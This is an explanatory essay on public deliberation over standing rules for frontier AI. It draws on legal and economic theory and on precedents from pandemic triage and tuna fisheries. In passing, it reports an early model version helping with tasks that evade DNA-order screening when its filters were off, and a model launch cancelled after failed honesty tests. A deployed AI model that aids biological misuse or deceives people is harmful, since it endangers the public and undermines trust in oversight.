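# Public deliberation on standing rules for AI instead of individual decisions

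## What does it mean to deliberate on rules instead of decisions?

Public deliberation on standing rules is a proposed way of giving ordinary people a say over advanced AI. A standing rule is one that people agree on before the cases it governs arise, and then apply to each case. For example, citizens would help set the rule for releasing AI models, and months or years later somebody else would use it to judge whether a company may release a particular model. In public deliberation, ordinary people, usually a group that mirrors the population, study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Its most elaborate form is the citizens' assembly.

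The first argument for deliberating on rules is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, decide on releases within days or weeks, while a citizens' assembly takes months. In a recent example, SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help people misuse biology, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received updated versions on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the testers first had access. A citizens' assembly meets for 18.8 days on average, spread over 47 weeks, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich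 democracies.

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a study of 289 deliberative processes, lists problems that deliberation handles badly: urgent decisions, decisions so far along that few options remain, matters of national security, and yes-or-no questions. Whether to release a frontier model is an urgent yes-or-no question that comes at the end of a long development process. It also touches national security if the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Deliberation works better for dilemmas about values, trade-offs and long-term problems. How much danger a society should accept from AI, and in return for what, looks like such a problem. The evidence comes from other fields, though. About half of the processes studied were local, and urban planning was the most common subject.

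### The kinds of standing rule

The simplest standing rule is a threshold, a point at which some duty begins. A capability threshold describes a level of ability in the model itself. OpenAI calls its threshold for hacking Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

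A risk threshold is instead a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which an activity is not acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The clause on setting these thresholds lists "trusted actors", including the companies' home governments, as sources of input but does not mention the public. Risk thresholds are better suited to public debate because people care about harm, not test scores. But capability thresholds are easier to check, because nobody has to estimate how often people who want to do damage will use a capable model.

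An if-then commitment sets a threshold and specifies what must happen if a model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment, or development itself, if the mitigations are not ready in time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023 and rewritten in February 2026, contained commitments of this form. If a model could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example through biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them, and to pause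 if it could not. The RSP is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks that sets out its thresholds, safeguards and decision procedure. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework.

Karnofsky wanted voluntary commitments to give regulators a tested template and developers a timetable of the protections they needed to build. He also had a political aim, which was for people who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two and people who never expected them to accept the same commitment. The sceptics could agree because they would have to do little beyond running tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made a similar case in 2024, arguing that no restriction takes effect until there is evidence that it should. This matters especially for public deliberation, because a citizen does not need a forecast of AI progress to say what should happen if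 a model could coach a novice through building a weapon.

Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long, and wanted regulation to follow. In the meantime, the primer allowed for an escape clause, which lets a party set aside its own rule under stated conditions. In Karnofsky's example, a company could do this if a developer that had not made the commitments was close to building more capable models.

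A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet before its developer makes it available to users. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold, one level below Critical, until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This criterion is part of an if-then commitment, but others, such as a minimum score on a test of honesty, could apply to every model regardless of its capabilities.

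A model specification is a published document that sets out how a developer's models should behave after release, including what they should refuse, whose instructions they should follow, and how they should treat contested questions. OpenAI has its Model Spec, on which it has sought public input, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version of that constitution with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Thresholds apply a few times a year, when a new model is ready, but a specification affects every conversation, so ordinary users often have first-hand experience of the questions it covers.

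### From deliberation to decision

The strategy has five steps, and they need different people.

In a typical assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. Selection alone can take two months, according to *Before the Assembly*, a guide from DemNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies. The members hear from and question experts, advocates and affected groups, discuss the options in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. For a standing rule on AI, they would judge what risks are acceptable and give their reasons. They might say what chance of a mass-casualty attack they would tolerate in exchange for faster medical research, or which decisions a machine should never make.

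Someone then drafts the rule. A recommendation that AI must not help terrorists is too vague to test, as Karnofsky's primer illustrates with the example of an AI that could guide a malicious person through producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. To make this testable, Karnofsky had to specify that the person had a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The primer also had to define a substantial chance of success, and suggested more than 10 percent. It left open how much damage would count as catastrophic. Setting these seemingly technical parameters involves a value judgement, since a 10 percent threshold allows models that a 1 percent threshold would stop, and expertise in biology can't settle which is right. If the public takes no part in the drafting, the drafter makes part of that judgement.

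It matters who drafts the rules. Transformer described three positions in the 2024 debate: companies could write commitments voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. None of these included a role for the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote and published their own frameworks.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and people use the results to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. The ideal test for Karnofsky's threshold would give novices a model and a laboratory, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar technical challenges or, much more cheaply, ask the model difficult questions about biology. A model that can't answer the questions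 is probably far from the threshold, but one that can may still be far from it too, so developers often leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

Evaluations also test the safeguards. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra tasks that involved evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. With the external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A good rule would not have required an assembly to find or fix this fault, because no assembly could have done so in the time available.

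At decision time, someone must say whether a rule applies to a particular model and what it requires. At OpenAI, this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises top management on whether deployment is safe enough. A rule can make this step much shorter. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra came the day after the company reached its conclusion, which it based on evaluations from the preceding few days. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, followed 27 days later.

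Publishing a rule does not by itself give anyone else a part in the decisions made under it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that it was made by a private company with strong financial reasons to release the model, whose competitors might choose differently. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether to allow their release. Governments would then interpret the rule instead of the company, but the public would still have no part in the decision.

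Last, a reviewer has to ask whether the decision followed the rule and, separately, whether the rule still fits the technology. On 18 August 2026, between its first warning about Astra and its final assessment, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond its existing Preparedness Framework. It said it would revise the framework and intended to involve external organisations.

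In this scheme the public takes part in the deliberation and can return for the review, but it has no role in evaluation or when decisions are made. Its role in drafting is unclear. The OECD's principles give assembly members the final say over the wording of their recommendations, but that does not give them a say over the wording of the rule. In practice the public has had even less influence. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, in a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, observed that AI companies had consulted the public on questions the companies chose and were not bound by the answers.

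### Which tasks suit an assembly

Xiyue Zhang, a 2026 Non-Trivial Research Fellow, argues explicitly for this division of work in a short August 2026 essay, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. The essay separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance.

One task is to articulate values, including how much risk a society is prepared to bear and for what purpose. Zhang thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this. The question is what people ought to want, and an assembly's slowness is an advantage because nobody is waiting for a diagnosis. Assemblies are less suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which has to be done quickly and takes specialised knowledge. The details that members would need in order to judge an incident could also be dangerous if they spread.

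Choosing an emergency response is harder to assign, because somebody must act quickly, yet in a democracy public authority should stay within limits that the public has accepted. Xiyue proposes that an assembly meet beforehand to help set those limits, and that officials act freely within them during an emergency. The assembly would then review whether institutions acted legitimately, because this task again involves comparing conduct with shared norms and allows time for thought.

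A companion post, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (2026), proposes who should do what after an incident. The developer preserves the evidence in the first hours but does not certify its own account of what happened, because it has commercial reasons to settle on a reassuring one. Independent experts then establish what the model did, and accountable officials decide whether to cut off access or warn other laboratories. Xiyue offers this as an early proposal, open to criticism. It assigns the job of defining acceptable harm in advance to "decision makers", which is inconsistent with the first essay, where citizens have that job.

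The division is sensible and agrees with what the OECD found about urgent decisions, but it rests on reasoning about the tasks, and its main example only partly supports it. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate worked out policies for reaching an existing emissions target, whereas a convention on AI risk would have to set the target itself. The secrecy that rules assemblies out of diagnosis is also a problem for the review task, because citizens cannot tell whether a company kept within its bounds unless they see much of the evidence it had.

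Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford and a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, doubts that there is time even to deliberate on rules in advance. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. Because AI may move too fast for that, she proposes starting with an online consultation in which AI models would consult very large numbers of people. This could produce a draft statement of principles within months, which slower deliberation among humans would then correct or replace. She concedes that the early draft would have limited legitimacy. Standing rules also have a deadline, which is the arrival of the first model to which they should apply.

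The strategy therefore depends on whether people can anticipate future risks when they write the rules, and on who interprets the rules afterward. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the commitments of the day might later look irrelevant, and that risks nobody had yet thought of might matter more. But Karnofsky also argued that foresight need not be perfect, because many dangers call for the same protections, such as strong security for model weights. Interpretation can also change a rule's effect. Under a rule that uses the words "sufficiently minimized," a cautious reader might hold back a model that a hurried reader would release. If a developer alone interprets such words, it can make a strict rule lenient without changing its text.

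## When is it better to decide in advance than case by case?

A developer that applies an existing rule avoids months of new deliberation, but someone is worse off whenever the rule fits a new model badly. Lawyers and economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly for courts, central banks and constitutions. Their arguments help identify which questions about AI a public body should settle early, though several of these arguments change when the public makes a rule and a company applies it.

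### Counting the cases

The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an article by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, for example by forbidding anyone to drive faster than 55 miles per hour. With a standard, they forbid only unreasonable speed, and a court decides afterwards what speed was unreasonable in the circumstances.

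A rule costs more to make than a standard, because lawmakers have to find the right answer for situations that may never come up, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to guess what a court will decide, often with paid advice, and the court then has to decide it. Lawmakers bear the cost of a rule once, while the cost of a standard comes back with every case, so the choice depends heavily on how often similar cases recur. It makes sense to study a solvent once and publish a limit if thousands of dry cleaners use it, but a court can judge a rare chemical later if a single factory will use it only once. Kaplow also finds that people are more likely to act as the law requires when officials announce its content beforehand.

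By this definition, many published rules for AI are partly standards. OpenAI's release criterion uses the words "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides most of what they mean when a model is waiting for release. An assembly that agreed on those words would have deliberated on a standard and left the company the harder work of deciding what counts as sufficient.

A simple inequality illustrates the trade-off. It is cruder than Kaplow's own analysis. Suppose that n decisions fall due during the life of a rule. Deliberating on the rule costs R, once. Deliberating on each decision separately costs D, which includes the cost of delay. The rule fits a share q of the cases badly, and each misfit causes a loss of L. With all the costs in the same unit, the rule is the better choice if

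R + nqL < nD.

Suppose there are n = 8 cases, making a rule takes R = 10 units, deliberating on one case takes D = 4, and each case the rule misfits adds a loss of L = 6. Deliberating on the eight cases separately takes 32 units. The total for the rule is 10 + 48q, where q is the share of cases it misfits, so the rule is better if q is below about 0.46. With n = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, separate deliberation takes 8 units, which is less than the 10 needed to make the rule, so the rule is worse even if it fits both cases perfectly.

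A rule about releases might plausibly be applied eight times, if a developer brings out four major models a year and rewrites its framework after two years. Anthropic kept its RSP for about two and a half years before rewriting it in February 2026. Fisheries managers and triage nurses apply their rules far more often, and a model specification applies to every conversation. When n is that large, the effort of making the rule is almost negligible per case, and the condition reduces to q < D/L. The public couldn't deliberate on each conversation anyway, so the only real choice is who writes the specification.

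Delay can also favour a rule, even for a decision that won't recur. A finished model that waited most of a year for a citizens' assembly would lose much of its commercial life. If that delay raises D to 12, a rule that costs 10 can be worth making for a single decision, as long as the chance of a misfit is below a third. But people will disagree about D. A company and a patient hoping for a new drug both count a year's delay as a serious loss, while someone who thinks models come out too fast may count it as a benefit. The calculation of whether an assembly should make rules therefore depends partly on a question the assembly itself would have to settle.

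The inequality omits the cost of applying the rule, and testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is expensive. It also assumes that citizens deciding case by case never make mistakes. If they do, L should measure only how much worse the rule does. Earlier decisions can also guide later ones. Kaplow recognised that a court interpreting a standard may set a precedent, which then works much like a rule for later cases. Similarly, if the first deliberation on a release settled most of the issues for the second, D would fall from case to case.

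An average loss is also a poor guide when a few misfits could be catastrophic. If one misfit in a hundred causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 6, the average loss rises to about 16, and with eight decisions the rule now has to fit at least 83 percent of cases.

A rule will also probably fit a smaller share of cases as it ages. Suppose it fits badly in 20 percent of the first four cases and 80 percent of the last four. Keeping the rule for all eight costs 34, compared with 32 for deliberating on each case separately. Dropping it after the fourth case and deliberating separately on the rest costs 30.8 in total. In a fast-moving field, a rule may be worth making only if somebody drops it in time.

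Making a rule more detailed can reduce the misfits. Kaplow separates the question of detail from the question of timing, since rules and standards can each be simple or intricate. If further drafting raised R from 10 to 14 but cut q from 0.4 to 0.2, the total over eight decisions would fall from 29.2 to 23.6. But drafters can only use what people know at the time, so extra drafting cannot cover an ability that nobody has imagined.

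Finally, the inequality compares a public rule with public deliberation on every decision, which no developer has offered. Realistically, the alternative is that the developer decides alone, which takes little time or effort, so saving time can't justify a public rule. The rule has to lead to better decisions than the developer would make at the last moment, and the arguments about commitment matter more to that question than the inequality does.

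### Deciding before the temptation arrives

A company with money at stake might make bad decisions about its own products, but even a well-meaning decision-maker can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule set in advance. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed this while assuming that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows exactly what its policies will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result more surprising than the familiar complaints about greedy despots and conflicting interests, because it holds even in a society of identical households.

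One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the best thing the government can do is pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. If people had known that the government would never protect the houses, no rational person would have lived there. Each decision was the best available at the time, yet the outcome is worse than a firm rule would have produced. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best beforehand is no longer the best once people have acted on their expectations.

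The mathematics is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each, and S the social goal. What people do in the first period depends on both policies, because they look ahead: x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂). Their later behaviour depends on both policies and on what they did before: x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂). A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as fixed and chooses p₂ so that

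∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A government that could settle both policies at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂p₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term measures how much people change their earlier behavior because they expect the later policy, and how much that change matters to society. A government deciding in the second period ignores the term because the first period is over. Deciding in advance and deciding case by case therefore lead to the same policy only if the term is zero.

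Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that sets policy afresh each year is therefore tempted to push inflation above what people expect. People come to anticipate this, and expected inflation rises until the harm from pushing inflation still higher would outweigh the gain in jobs. The country ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

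A frontier model in the last weeks before release resembles the house on the flood plain. The developer has spent the money, customers are waiting, and strong protection for the model's weights would take many months to build. Releasing the model with the existing protection may then look like the best choice, even to a conscientious manager or regulator. If the company's staff and investors expect that choice, they have less reason to pay for strong protection early. A rule they expect to be enforced changes what they do a year before the decision. Karnofsky's timetable of protections depends on this effect.

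The public can also be tempted to change a rule after others have relied on it. Once someone has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it freely, but Kydland and Prescott point out that few would seriously consider abolishing the patent at that point, because inventors would expect it. Likewise, a developer that has paid for every safeguard in a release criterion is in a weak position if the public then asks for more. Developers who expect this will spend less on meeting the criterion, so a public that wants early investment in safety has to accept some limit on its freedom to change the terms.

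Time inconsistency is a strong reason to decide early when earlier investment depends heavily on the later decision. This is probably the case for security and other safeguards that take a long time to prepare. Time inconsistency gives no strong reason to decide early on questions such as how a model should discuss abortion or immigration, because little earlier investment depends on the answer and a developer can change the behaviour later. The large number of conversations is still a strong reason to decide those questions in advance.

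The argument also assumes that people believe the rule. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple, easily understood rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years. In AI, a rule with that delay would stay in place through several generations of models. A developer that can rewrite its rule quickly has committed to very little.

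The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster described a similar problem within a single person. His example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) was Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens' song without steering for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Elster called this self-binding, or precommitment. A person makes a later choice more likely by changing something in the outside world now, so that the choice no longer depends on willpower. Throwing away cigarettes is a form of precommitment, but merely resolving to stop smoking is not.

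Many writers have applied the idea to constitutions. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's later book, traces this use to Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal order that breaks established law. The comparison implies that a binding rule needs people, like Ulysses's crew, who are willing to refuse orders that break it and can do so safely. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, would have to resist the top management it advises.

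By 2000, though, Elster had changed his mind about constitutions. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) largely credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that politicians and voters try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and notes that Ulysses also constrained others, by stopping his rowers' ears with wax. In the same book, he doubts whether constitutions bind at all, since a society, unlike a person, has hardly anything outside itself to enforce the constraint.

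Seip's remark applies to public deliberation on AI. A developer that writes its own safety framework is at least trying to bind itself, whereas citizens who write a rule for the developer are binding somebody else. That may be legitimate, as it is with food safety law, but the justification has to come from the public's right to protect itself, because a company that never agreed to the rule has no promise to honour. Elster's other doubt is less serious here, because a company could give someone outside itself, such as a court, a government or a business partner, the power to hold it to a rule. A company makes little use of this option when it publishes a framework on its own website and may amend it at will.

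The earlier decision may not always be the better one, either. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent later ones made in passion. An assembly that meets a year before a release is calmer than a company in the week of a launch, but it also knows less. Ulysses knew what was coming because Circe had told him where the sirens were and what their song would do. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay that borrows the title of Elster's book, reports a question put to graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In the story, they can tell by whether he is tied to the mast. But when a developer asks to be released from its rule because the facts have changed, it may be right or it may be giving in to commercial pressure. Whoever judges the request needs access to the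 evidence and must be someone the developer can't overrule.

### Choosing before people know where they stand

Rules made early may also be fairer. Brennan and Buchanan (2000) make this argument in *The Reason of Rules*, a book on constitutional economics first published in 1985. People voting on a single decision can usually tell whether they will gain or lose. When they choose a rule that will apply to many future decisions, this is much harder to predict, so they have a selfish reason to pick a rule that treats everyone tolerably. Econlib's review of the book, *Rules for Non-Radicals*, explains that this uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement, but calls it an open question whether the effect is large enough to produce the unanimous agreement that Brennan and Buchanan took as their ideal.

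The argument resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that both Rawls and Buchanan thought rules get their authority because people choose them under fair conditions. But Rawls asks people to imagine their ignorance, while Buchanan relies on ignorance they really have. The standard example, in another essay at Econlib, is the law on liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly all of them could agree on the same law.

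Few people can tell whether a looser release rule for frontier AI will bring them a better medical treatment or a cyberattack on their hospital. A randomly chosen assembly is better placed than a panel of interested parties to use this uncertainty to decide impartially. It is best to do this before the test results for a particular model are known, because afterwards the waiting customers, competitors and investors know which answer suits them.

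Not everyone is uncertain about how AI will affect them, though. A call-centre worker has a fair idea of what more capable models will mean for that job. The developer has the clearest view, because it knows which models it is training and roughly what they can do. If it drafts a threshold shortly before a launch, it can tell whether its own product will pass. This is a good reason to involve the public at the drafting stage.

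Brennan and Buchanan's argument works best for general, long-lasting rules, because people can't predict far ahead how a rule will affect them. Rules for AI are often short-lived. If people expect a rule to be rewritten after the next two or three models, they can guess how it will affect them until then, and they go back to bargaining over their interests. A rule meant to last longer is fairer but will probably fit more cases badly. Not knowing one's own position is also different from not knowing what the rule will do to anybody. Citizens who don't know what a threshold means in practice may agree on it easily, but their agreement is worth little.

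### Cases that the text does not settle

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why no drafter can settle everything beforehand. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe where competent speakers disagree, which Hart called their open texture. Careful drafting can shrink the fringe but can't remove it, for two reasons. Drafters don't know every combination of facts that will arise. They also haven't fully decided what they want, because they have never had to weigh quiet in the park against the pleasure of children with toy cars, and somebody has to make that choice when the case arrives.

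Hart still saw a use for rules. Most cars are clearly cars, and people follow rules every day without asking a judge. But he warned against pretending that unclear cases don't exist. If officials fix a word's meaning so that it always covers certain things, they decide in advance questions that people could answer sensibly only once they came up.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking leaves some cases open. It is hard to say whether a model works without human help if a person has to choose the target, or whether the threshold covers a model that succeeds only when a thousand copies work together. Even the word "model" has borderline cases, since developers change a model's tools and safeguards after its release.

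Public deliberation helps with only one of Hart's two difficulties. Citizens cannot foresee facts that experts have missed, but they can say more about what they want. If an assembly explains that it fears attacks by untrained people and would accept slower progress to prevent them, a later interpreter can see that a thousand cheap copies working together fall within the rule's purpose. The recorded reasons may then be more useful than the number in the threshold. But Hart was writing mainly about judges, who hear both sides and publish their reasoning. A company that interprets a rule privately has the same freedom in unclear cases without those checks.

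Hart's advice appears to conflict with that of Kydland and Prescott, who thought ignorance was a reason for simple, fixed rules. They argued that until economists understood the business cycle, constant tax rates and steady growth of the money supply were safer than active management. The difference is that they saw steady money growth as a fairly safe default, whereas people disagree about whether the safe default in AI is to hold a model back or release it. A fixed rule for unfamiliar AI cases has to take a side in that disagreement.

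Economists have studied the same gap in contracts. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1990) start from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency, so someone must decide what happens in the cases it omits. They call this power the residual right of control and identify it with ownership. If a publisher has ordered 2,000 copies of a book and the contract doesn't mention a reprint, the printer decides whether to run the press again, because the printer owns the press.

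Control over the gaps also affects what people do beforehand. In these models, the parties first invest in their joint venture, then bargain when an unforeseen situation arises. The owners of the essential asset get a better deal because they can threaten to walk away with it. The other party foresees this and invests less. In these models, control should therefore tend to go to the party whose investment matters most to the venture.

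A developer owns the weights and the computers, and it sees the test results first. The developer therefore decides whatever a public rule leaves open, unless the rule or the law gives that power to somebody else. The public is in a weaker position than the publisher, who can offer the printer more money. An assembly disbands when its work is done, so nobody is left to bargain on its behalf when a model appears that nobody foresaw.

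The theory's advice on who should have control carries over less well. Grossman, Hart and Moore were asking how two parties can get the most from a venture, but the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall mainly on people outside it. Applied mechanically, the theory might favour the developer, whose investment creates the model. An assembly can still learn from it to decide who rules on cases the threshold does not settle as deliberately as it decides the threshold itself. It could give those cases to an outside body, or it could set a default, such as that a model stays unreleased while the question is open. That default would hold back some harmless models, but it would also give the developer, which is usually the first to notice such a case, a strong reason to report it.

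## How have rules made in advance fared in other fields?

Hospitals, fisheries and finance ministries have tried to settle hard questions in advance so that officials could act quickly, with very different results. American states had to rewrite their plans for rationing ventilators in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Formulas for setting the catch of one species of tuna have held since 2011. Governments often break their own budget rules. None of these fields closely resembles frontier AI, but they give some evidence of what a rule needs in order to work.

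### Scarce ventilators

If a severe pandemic leaves a hospital with too few ventilators, somebody has to decide very quickly which patients get one. The decision depends heavily on values, and planners can foresee it years ahead, so it is well suited to early deliberation. Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2018), in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, describe 15 half-day forums they held across Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014 to inform a future state plan.

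The forums brought together 324 people. Eight of the forums were for the general public and seven were for health and disaster workers, whom the organisers kept separate so that their expertise would not sway everyone else. In groups of five to nine, with trained facilitators, participants considered what should happen in a severe influenza pandemic when there are too few ventilators, and whether staff may ever take one patient off a ventilator to save another, knowing that the first will die without it. They then questioned a panel of experts, who were told to give facts but not their opinions.

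Participants discussed six principles, then said in a survey how often each should guide decisions. The figures below are the shares who answered "often" or "always".

| Principle | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Favour those most likely to survive the current illness | 71% |
| Favour those likely to live longest after recovery | 56% |
| Favour those with special value to others in a pandemic | 48% |
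| Favour those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 30% |
| First come, first served | 21% |
| Lottery | 4% |

Few participants thought any one principle was enough, and the group disagreed about which should come first. Among the health and disaster workers, 55 percent put length of life after recovery first, compared with 29 percent of the public. Black participants were much less likely than white participants to want that principle used often, and more likely to favour first come, first served.

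The question that divided people most was whether staff should take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. After discussion, 63 percent said staff should sometimes do this, 22 percent said never and 15 percent were unsure. About half of those who answered both before and after the discussion changed their minds. Biddison and colleagues point out that without such transfers, any plan becomes first come, first served once the ventilators run out, and participants had ranked that principle near the bottom. Some participants therefore held preferences that no single plan could satisfy, and the drafters had to choose between them.

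The forums had weaknesses as a model of public deliberation. The organisers could not afford random selection, and 63 percent of the lay participants had a college degree. The forums lasted half a day, far less than a typical citizens' assembly. Some participants feared that rationing would repeat existing inequalities. Others wanted prisoners or undocumented immigrants to wait behind people they considered more deserving, a view that a state can't simply copy into a rule.

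In *Too Many Patients* (2018), Biddison, Faden and colleagues then proposed a framework for disasters in which an executive order had authorised rationing. It used a basic scoring system, with adjustments for particular considerations. RESOLVE, the organisation that managed the forums, credits them in *Allocating Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* with helping Maryland prepare for COVID-19.

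*Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, a review of published US state plans from April 2020, found no explicit guidance in nearly 20 states. Only five plans, one of them a draft, covered everything that a national expert committee had recommended in 2009. Those five specified who could activate the plan and when they should do so.

Formal activation of crisis standards, the official name for such plans, was uncommon. *540 Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* (Chrisco, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports only that "several states" implemented them. Idaho, for example, activated its standards statewide in September 2021. Activation allows hospitals to ration care but does not show that any patient went without a ventilator, so even the states that activated their standards learned little about how well the scoring worked.

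In *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2*, James Tabery of the University of Utah reports that states across the US revised their triage protocols in the spring and summer of 2020 because of concerns about discrimination by age and disability. In April 2020, the civil-rights office of the US health department closed a case against Alabama after the state withdrew a 2010 plan that appeared to let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Tabery thinks that even after the revisions, some protocols could still put patients with conditions such as diabetes at a disadvantage.

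These complaints came years after the protocols were written, when hospitals were already filling up. Disability groups and civil-rights lawyers could have raised them during drafting, since none of the objections depended on the new virus. The Maryland forums would not have replaced their input, because a majority there favoured giving priority to people likely to live longest, a principle that can count against many disabled patients.

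*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, published in December 2020, notes that researchers had not tested the leading American triage criteria on a large scale in rich countries. A later simulation, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, used the records of 3,707 adult admissions in a New York hospital system between April 2020 and May 2021. With one bed for every two patients, ranking people by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 years of life per thousand patients, while a protocol proposed in Maryland, which ignored age, saved 8.5 lives and 420 years.

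That is a poor result by the standards of the forums, whose participants cared most about survival and years of life. They were much less keen on favouring the young, and might have kept that view even if it meant 20 more deaths per thousand patients. But no one could tell them how many more deaths it would mean, and researchers are still building the tools to do so. *Simulating crisis triage*, a framework from May 2026, notes that most protocols score a patient's failing organs on a single day, and leaves open how well such rules perform in a long emergency.

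### Catch limits for southern bluefin tuna

Governments that fish for southern bluefin tuna set a limit on the total catch through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). They struggled for almost a decade to agree on that limit because the scientific assessments were so uncertain, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010). Because deciding case by case had failed, they began work in 2002 on a rule that would set the limit by formula.

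Fisheries scientists call such a formula a harvest control rule, and the process for choosing one is called management strategy evaluation. First the members agree on an objective. For this tuna, the objective is at least an even chance that the breeding stock will exceed 30 percent of its initial level by 2035. Scientists then build simulated fish populations that cover the range of plausible views about the real one. They test many candidate rules on all of these populations over many simulated years and compare the results, and the commission picks one rule. From then on the formula, the kinds of data it uses and the methods of analysis stay fixed, and every three years the scientists enter new data and calculate a limit.

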